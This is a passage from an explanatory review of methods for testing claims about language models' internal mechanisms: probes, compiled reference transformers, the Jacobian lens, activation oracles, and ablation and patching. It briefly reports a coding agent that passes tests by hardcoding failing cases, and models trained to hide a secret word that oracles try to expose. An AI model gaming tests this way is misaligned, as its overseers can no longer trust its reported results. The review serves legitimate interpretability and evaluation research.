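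These references also help set the pass mark. If the program avoids the listed ingredient in 100% of its recipes and the disconnected assistant avoids it in 70%, because most recipes don't contain it, a pass mark of 60% would be useless. Barez and colleagues, who propose a general framework for evaluating claims about internal mechanisms, concede that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and need this kind of calibration.

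Testers should choose the threshold before they see the results. He and colleagues counted the attention heads needed to carry the answer in five models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Every model needed two heads at a success threshold of 90%, but some needed three at 95%. A tester who chose the threshold afterwards could report either that the models agreed or that they differed. Small samples are another source of error. When He and colleagues judged each claim by the average over 100 prompts alone, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was still 16%.

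Testers also have to choose a method of analysis. Researchers judge whether a circuit (a small set of connected components) accounts for a behaviour by disabling everything outside it. They do this by replacing the activations there with zeros, averages or values from another input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement can change the verdict and even reverse the ranking of methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of analysis and concludes that evidence about circuits is not robust to these choices. A tester who cannot justify one choice beforehand should report the results under several.

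Registering a claim in advance is practical, at least for small models. Before running tests on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered their claims about circuits, along with the candidate sets of heads and the expected number of interventions. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims. They had used searches and pilot runs to select promising claims before registering them, so the high success rate is weak evidence about claims that designers make before looking inside a model.

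Another control is to disable randomly chosen components. If disabling ten attention heads halves the assistant's recall of allergies, disabling ten others might do the same, because damage of that size could disrupt almost anything. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with the effect of disabling random sets of the same size. They also propose measuring specificity, defined as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If disabling the heads lowers recall of allergies, birthdays and addresses by 40 percentage points each, specificity for allergies is one third. The heads may support memory in general or an even broader function. Probes also need controls, because a classifier can succeed without revealing anything the model uses.

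Finally, the tester should repeat the training where possible. In one study, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task, tracking whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A finding about one trained model may not hold for the next version, even if the designers change only the random seed.

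### Models with a known mechanism

For tests that look inside a neural network, researchers need a reference network whose mechanism they already know, rather than an ordinary program. The most direct way to get such a network is to build it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates readable programs into transformer weights. The compiler makes a graph of the program's steps, converts each step into an attention or feed-forward block, arranges the blocks in layers and fills in the weight matrices.

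One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given "x a c x", a feed-forward layer marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The model's layers have to alternate between attention and feed-forward, so the compiler adds two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end. This makes the model a good check on an interpretability tool, which should find the marks and the averages in the right places and assign no role to either idle layer.

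Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activations, so a tool could do well on them and fail on an ordinary model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to close this gap by training 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. During training they copied a component's activations from one input's run into another's. The output had to change as it would in the program if the component had a role there, and stay the same if it didn't. An earlier version of the method lacked the second requirement, and its networks gave correct answers partly by using components outside the intended circuit.

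Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect, clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to mask. An earlier comparison, on circuits that researchers had mostly found by hand, had not shown either method to be clearly better. But the new result may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the models, because Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients and their training left these very small. The circuits themselves are also in some doubt, because zeroing the activations of components outside them affected the output, though this method is widely considered unreliable.

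Models of this kind can show how often a tool misses real components or reports false ones. A tool that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a large model. Success is less informative because each model performs only one simple task. Even so, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) considers circuits known by construction the clearest source of ground truth. Formal proofs can guarantee that a circuit agrees with a model over a range of inputs, but they do not show that it is the only such circuit.

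*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) installs a symbolic program as the attention mechanism of a small circuit. For circuits simple enough to encode, a solver can check the claim that the circuit makes the same decision as the program on every input in a stated range, and can refute it by finding an input where they differ.

### Human labels as a standard

For ordinary trained models, researchers often judge a new explanation by comparing it with one published by human experts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this standard less reliable than it appears. They built an AI research agent that designs experiments to work out what the components of a circuit do, and compared its explanations with those from six earlier circuit analyses.

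In one of these, human researchers had labelled an attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would have counted a reasonable doubt as an error. The label might still suit the narrower task the original researchers studied, but it did not specify how often, or on which texts, the head had to behave this way. The 150 passages could have refuted a more specific claim, such as that the head attends most to the previous token in at least 90% of cases on general text.

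Agreement with the experts can also mislead, because the agent may have memorised their findings. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could recite the heads in one famous circuit, and their roles, without doing any experiments. To test whether the agent relied on this knowledge, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memorisation alone cannot explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

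Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that requires no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score how interchangeable the heads within a group are, from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning more interchangeable. For the famous circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28, but for a task about coloured objects, the experts' groups scored only 0.02. Expert labels evidently capture some real similarities between heads, but not enough to be treated as the correct grouping.

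### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about mechanisms should meet three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same finding recurs across runs and holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it correctly anticipates behaviour nobody has yet observed.

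They illustrate the standards with a translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron may represent "doctor", which would mean the model is inferring gender from profession. Or it may represent "male", in which case its influence on the choice of gender is no evidence of bias. Both readings fit every training sentence, so repeating the experiment on those sentences can't distinguish them. Researchers need to test sentences about a female doctor and a male nurse, for which the two readings make different predictions.

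Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Concept bottleneck models make predictions through concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Attention maps show which tokens a model attends to.

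| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The case against sparse autoencoders is the most detailed, and includes a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The other verdicts come with less argument, and any verdict on a whole method can only be approximate because how well a method works depends heavily on the claim being tested. A probe can test quite well the claim that the activations contain the cashew allergy, but it cannot settle alone whether the model uses the allergy to choose recipes. Attention maps could also support a falsifiable claim if it were only about where a head attends,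 as the check on the previous-token head showed.

### The case for staying with behaviour

Given these difficulties, some researchers would instead work on better tests of behaviour. In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) agree that a score may not show how a system succeeds. For example, one coding agent may pass the tests by hardcoding the cases that failed, while another repairs the underlying bug. They propose studying the agent's sequence of actions and varying its environment. By their definition, a behavioural test should give different results for any two agents that differ in the property of interest, even if their scores match.

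That is a good standard, and the cooking assistant shows how far a behavioural test can go towards meeting it. The test is to edit the allergy record and compare the recipes. Cherep, Singh and Maes ran a similar experiment, altering prices and ratings on shopping sites to find out what influenced agents' choices.

But no test can meet the standard if the property never shows up in the behaviour being observed. The two networks that He and colleagues constructed are an exact example. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is a limit of output-only evidence, and that records of internal states can distinguish two systems that behave alike if their computations differ systematically. Cherep, Singh and Maes might not object, since they regard interpretability as complementary, with behavioural tests used to find a pattern and internal analysis used to explain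 how the system produces it.

Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical of internal methods. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they criticise research that attributes beliefs, desires or intentions to language models on the basis of internal evidence. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have found something like belief, but it may equally have found what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe the system's behaviour.

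Similarly, suppose a probe finds the cashew allergy in the cooking assistant's activations whenever the user asks for dinner ideas. The model may represent the allergy as a fact about this user or as a ban on cashews for the whole conversation. If every test concerns the user's own dinner, neither the probe nor the recipes will distinguish these possibilities. Asking for a dish to take to a neighbour who loves cashews would help to tell them apart.

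This argument strongly supports testing in varied contexts, but it gives less support for preferring behaviour to internal evidence, because researchers can run probes in varied contexts too. Another of Friedman and Duede's examples even ends with the discovery of an internal mechanism. Scientists watched weakly electric fish catch prey, learned from this which signals to apply, and then found the mechanism that filters those signals. Behavioural tests seem the better place to start, since they are easy to run and can show where the intended mechanism and its rivals would produce different behaviour. Internal tests become necessary when no practical behavioural test can distinguish the mechanisms, or when the claim is about what remains inside the system, for example after a deletion.

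### When several mechanisms would do

More than one explanation of a network's internal mechanism may be acceptable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for a complete list of candidate explanations. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search method returned circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. A tester who finds two different circuits therefore cannot tell whether they amount to the same mechanism without exchanging them and measuring the effect.

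Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by making the claim only as specific as their purpose requires. The cooking company wants the recipe to depend on the stored allergy until the user deletes that record. It has no reason to care whether two attention heads or three carry the word "cashews" from the record to the answer. He and colleagues found this sort of difference in a family of models that recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. One model needs two heads, while the smaller and larger ones need three. The claim that some small set of heads is enough is true of all of them.

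A claim can also be too general. "The record influences the answer" would be true of an assistant that gives more cautious answers about all nuts whenever it finds any medical record. A claim that the answer changes to match the particular ingredient when the tester edits the record would exclude that assistant, but would still allow the mechanism to use any number of heads.

### The access each test needs

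Testing the write, keep and read stages requires access to the store and its logs, but not to the language model's internals. For the use stage, a tester can start with the model's outputs if the company allows changes to the record.

Token probabilities make the same test more sensitive. Suppose the assistant suggests cashews in only 2% of its curries when it doesn't have the record. A tester who sees only the text needs about 150 runs without the record to have a 95% chance of seeing cashews at least once. If the tester can also read the probability of "cashews" at a suitable point in the recipe, one run with the record and one without may show that the probability is lower with it.

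A tester must read the model's activations to find out whether the content of the record reaches the later layers, and must change them to find out whether that content has an effect there. Anyone with the weights can do both, and can also train the model further to see whether apparently lost knowledge returns. Repeating the original training also requires the data and the training procedure, which usually only the developer has. Barez and colleagues note that outside testers often cannot see a deployed model's activations.

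A tester with only partial access to a system can be unable to answer a question however much data they collect. In one experiment by He and colleagues, recordings of three units in a four-unit network were compatible with very different values of the property being measured, because the fourth unit had no detectable effect on those recordings. In a larger network with two hidden units, recordings of any length could not distinguish certain mechanisms, but setting one hidden unit to a chosen value did. For an outside tester, permission to change one hidden component may therefore be more useful than a much longer log.

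## Reading internal states with probes

A tester who can read a model's activations can look for the cashew allergy there as well as in the model's recipes. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier like those Allen-Zhu and Li used on their biography models. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to recover word classes, semantic roles and sentence length from the layers of language networks.

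### Training and testing a probe

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the cooking assistant's activations distinguish users with a nut allergy from other users. The tester writes 2,000 conversations that end with a request for a recipe. Half have an allergy record in the context, and half have a record of similar length about something else, such as a dislike of coriander. The tester runs the model on each conversation and saves each layer's activations at the last token. A model with 40 layers yields 40 sets of 2,000 vectors, and the tester trains one probe on each set.

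A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector of activations by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). Training changes the probe's weights and constant but not the language model. Researchers often prefer linear probes because these probes do little computation of their own, so if one succeeds, the property was probably easy to read from the activations.

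The tester trains each probe on some of the conversations and measures its accuracy on the rest. Comparing accuracy across layers shows where the property becomes readable. The vector that enters the first layer contains little more than the identity of the current token, so a probe that is accurate on that vector has probably found a difference in how the requests end.

Held-out conversations from the same batch share the quirks of the training conversations, so the tester also needs different kinds of inputs. In some, the user might mention the allergy in Spanish or on a medical form, and in others the user might love cashews and have no allergy. A probe that outputs "allergy" for the cashew lovers is detecting mentions of nuts. Lee and colleagues' example of a neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male" poses the same problem.

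### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is also a trained model, and with enough examples it may learn to produce the right labels from information that has little to do with the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. They studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and for the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. If each occurrence had a new random tag, there would be no fixed tag to memorise, and any probe would score at chance on new text.

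Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose a probe identifies whether users have an allergy with 95% accuracy. For the control task, the tester gives each user a random label, keeps it the same across that user's conversations, and retrains the probe to predict it. If the retrained probe is 88% accurate on new conversations with the same users, selectivity is only 7 points. The original probe could have achieved most of its accuracy by recognising individual users.

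Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and reduced accuracy on parts of speech almost not at all. Choosing selectivity over accuracy can also change the conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26).

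*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal solution to the control task is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

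These objections weaken the case for using selectivity to rank all probes, but they matter less if the tester designs the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, margins that position alone cannot explain.

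### Measuring effort by description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. She can compress the labels with a probe, much as a language model can compress text. Bob needs the same probe to decode them, so the total includes the bits needed to convey the probe.

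In online coding, Alice sends a small first batch of labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its probabilities to encode the next one. Before each later batch, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. If there are K possible labels, each label in the first batch takes log₂ K bits, and each later label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current probe gives it. A property that is easy to read from the activations produces a short message, because the probe needs few examples to predict it well.

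Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe needs 1 bit per label before it has learned a property and 0.3 bits per label afterward. If it learns the property from 100 examples, the message takes 3,070 bits. If it needs 5,000 examples, the message takes 6,500 bits, though the final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov also used variational coding, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the code length was 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for random tags. Online coding gave similar lengths, 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real ones (163 kilobits against 267). Code length also varied less than accuracy when they changed the probe's size. Code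 length seems to be the better measure of how accessible a property is, but it does not show whether the model uses that property.

### From presence to use

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing the property from its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. In a common version, the tester trains a linear probe and scales its weight vector w to length one. For each activation vector h, the tester computes h′ = h − (w·h)w, which removes the part of h that lies along w. The old probe now gives the same answer for every input. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so the tester removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The model then continues its computation from the edited activations.

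If the assistant starts suggesting cashews to allergic users, it was probably using something in the directions the tester erased. But those directions may carry more than the allergy. For example, they may also carry the number of portions if the allergic users in the training data mostly cooked for one. As with attention heads, the tester should also compare the result with that of erasing the same number of random directions.

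The result is also hard to interpret if the recipes do not change. The allergy information may survive in a form that linear probes cannot read. A later layer may also restore it, because if the tester erased it only at the last token, attention can copy it again from the record earlier in the context. A probe on the later layers would show whether it had been restored.

### The Jacobian lens

An ordinary probe can find only the property the tester thought to look for. Several newer methods instead put activations into words. Anthropic researchers introduced one of these, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a slight change to a vector in a middle layer would alter the final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones, which gives a table of sensitivities called a Jacobian matrix. Averaging it over positions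 and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer, which captures what an activation tends to make the model write across prompts.

To read an activation h, the tester multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual final step, which scores every token. The output is a list of tokens ranked by score. The older logit lens applies the final step directly to h, as if the middle layers represented information in the same way as the last one.

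The researchers tested the lens by changing the activations it reads. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the activations with the ant component, the answer became 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which makes it unlikely that the spider component simply contained the number 8.

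They also found that the model could represent information without using it for the task at hand. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed which language the model said the passage was in, and changed the famous author it named in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

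Another experiment showed that only a small part of a successful probe's direction may matter to the model's answer. The researchers built probes for unspoken intermediate facts, such as the country in a question about its capital, and split each probe into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

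The lens also misses things. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the model had to state the line length, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the model's answer. The basic lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible.

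Even a clear readout from the lens needs interpretation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the readout as an average over anticipated outputs, which mixes predictions of the next few tokens with more important concepts. A word near the top may therefore be one the model is about to write rather than one it is reasoning with. A comment in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* also points out that the lens identifies the variables a model holds but reveals little about how the model computes them.

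### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles from copies of the models they wanted to examine. They gave the oracle a prompt containing placeholder tokens followed by a question, and added the examined model's activations at the placeholder positions after the oracle's second layer. The training tasks, with roughly one million examples in total, included answering questions about hidden instructions, making yes-or-no classifications and predicting nearby words.

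They then tested the oracles on models with known secrets. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that didn't use internal states did better than the oracle.

A correct answer from an oracle may reflect only the input text. Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the surrounding words, and the oracle can answer from those words as any reader could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for it with a forerunner of the oracles in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* A Llama model averaged 64% on a standard set of factual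 questions whether it received activations or only the text.

Li and colleagues also showed that the describing model can supply facts of its own. They taught it facts about fictional people whom the examined model had never encountered, then gave it the examined model's activations for those people's names. Those activations could not have supplied the facts, so a faithful description would have left them out. But between 12% and 45% of the describing model's answers matched what it had been taught, depending on the attribute, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

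A stricter test keeps the words the same and changes the information the model is given. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared identical passages of reasoning from runs in which the problem was complete and runs in which it lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases. It did sometimes pick up more than the text revealed. When the experimenters pushed the activations slightly towards a pirate theme, the oracle detected the theme before the writing visibly changed.

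In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some poor results came from the scoring. On one task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No", but its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well. They improved the training and suggested asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of the ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left just 19.4% of the items. Agreement between samples cannot remove a consistent bias, such as that of the oracle in the earlier tests, which repeatedly predicted 10 or 12 for arithmetic problems regardless of the real answer.

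Natural language autoencoders add a check during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Descriptions earned a higher reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The researchers also edited descriptions and fed the resulting changes back into the examined model. When they replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" in the description, the model's couplet changed accordingly about half the time.

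The descriptions still contained made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one included a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than those about details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could check these claims against the text, but they had no such reference for claims about what the model believes, so they used the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they tested with other methods.

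### What a positive or negative result establishes

Suppose a linear probe detects the cashew allergy in new kinds of conversation and performs clearly better than it does on control tasks. The tester can conclude that, for inputs like these, the activations at that layer and position carry easily readable information about the allergy. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance when the tester disconnects the store, the information evidently came from the store. To claim that the assistant uses this information to choose recipes, the tester needs evidence from an intervention such as erasure or a swap.

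A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Suppose two activations can each be 0 or 1, and they differ exactly when the user has an allergy. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe trained on these cases in equal numbers will do no better than chance. A probe with a small hidden layer can get every case right, but it can also memorise more, so it needs a control task. A probe can also fail because the tester chose the wrong layer or position, or collected too few examples. The tester can check whether the procedure works by running it on a reference model known to contain the information.

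A model can also store information that is missing from the activations a tester saved. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional people, and the models answered more than 80% of open questions about them correctly. On a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25% accuracy using activations from prompts that gave just a person's name. One possible reason is that a model retrieves a fact such as a person's favourite food from its weights only when the prompt calls for it. Before concluding that a model lacks a fact, for instance after unlearning, a tester should therefore at least probe the model while it answers a question about that fact.

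## Changing internal components and measuring the effect

To find out whether the cooking assistant uses the allergy information in its activations, a tester has to change those activations, as in amnesic probing and the swaps made with the Jacobian lens. Ablation and activation patching are more general ways to do this. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and activation patching replaces it with that component's contribution on another input.

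### Ablation, patching and interchange

In an ablation, the tester runs the model normally and records some measure of its answer, such as the probability of "cashews". The tester then runs the same prompt while overwriting the output of one component, and compares the two answers. The simplest replacement is a list of zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the component's average output across many texts, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

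Either replacement destroys everything the component carries. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", one component may carry the language of the sentence, the need for a place name and the identity of the landmark, and losing any of these could spoil the answer "Rome". Patching isolates one of them by using a second prompt that differs only in that respect:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
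2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", for which the answer should be "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", then repeat the procedure for other components.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the answer by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The result of a patch is easier to compare across prompts as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

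recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run, the recovered fraction is 5.6/7, or 0.8.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary for keeping the answer. Suppose two of the cooking assistant's attention heads can each carry information about the allergy from the record to the recipe. Restoring either head is sufficient, but disrupting only one changes nothing, so neither is necessary. If the recipe needs both heads at once, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two cases to OR and AND gates. A tester who patches in only one direction will miss the heads in one of the two cases.

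A late component can also look sufficient on its own when it depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already reflects the head's output.

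An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm by using it to predict the result of a patch. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the tester thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The tester runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and copies the activations that supposedly hold the sum of 4 and 5 into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the tester is right, the network should output 9 + 3, or 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the activations held the total from the first run instead. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

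The first sum may be spread over many activations that also carry other things. Researchers therefore often change coordinates before swapping. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the new activation vector is

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A(h_target) + D A(h_source))

A converts a vector to the new coordinates, D selects the coordinates that supposedly hold the first sum, and A⁻¹ converts the result back. Distributed alignment search trains A until the swaps produce the predicted answers.

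### Dissociating recitation from reasoning

An ablation that lowers a model's score on one task may have damaged the model in general. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, damage to a different part also has the reverse effect.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to remove a language model's ability to recite its training text. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They split the feed-forward weights into components and ranked them by their average curvature over about 20 million tokens. Curvature is roughly how sharply the model's prediction loss rises when a component changes. A component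 that many texts share has high average curvature, while one used for only a few memorised passages has low average curvature because it rarely affects the loss. In three late layers, the researchers kept the top-ranked components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

The original model continued memorised passages word for word for 48 tokens in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. The edited model's scores were 66–74% of the original's in mathematics, 74–86% on factual questions answered from memory, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, and 95–106% in logical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while on true-or-false logic expressions it rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly until the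 last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

This is a single dissociation between recitation and logical reasoning, and it may only reflect how sensitive each task is to damage. One wrong token spoils an exact recitation, so a model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently, would complete only about 3% of 48-token passages. A model can be damaged much more and still answer a true-or-false question correctly. Broad but mild damage might therefore produce a similar ranking of tasks.

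Merullo and colleagues also report results for BalancedSubnet, an older method that uses memorised passages to learn which weights to disable. Together, the two edits produce a double dissociation between multistep arithmetic and word sorting. Deleting low-curvature components cut the arithmetic score from 29.2% to 11.6% and left word sorting at 13.6%. BalancedSubnet hardly affected arithmetic (27.2%) but cut word sorting to 0.4%. The first result therefore can't be explained by arithmetic being the more fragile task. But the model was tested on 27 tasks, and a pair with opposite effects is easier to find among so many. BalancedSubnet also made the model print "measure measure measure" in response to many memorised passages and some ordinary text, so it may have disrupted the written answers to the sorting task more than the ability to sort. A double dissociation between logical reasoning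 and recitation would require an edit that impaired reasoning but spared recitation, and none of the edits did this.

The model may not have memorised its sums, even though it lost arithmetic along with recitation. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether it did or whether exact calculation relies on specialised weights that few other texts use. The pattern of errors might help distinguish these explanations, as it would help distinguish the table of sums from the carrying program.

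### When other components compensate

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the logit difference between the two names is normally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A tester who removed only the three main heads might therefore conclude that they hardly matter.

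McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. This happened even though the model was trained without the technique of randomly disabling parts of the network, which encourages redundancy. The compensation is usually incomplete (Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70%), so some of the original effect remains visible.

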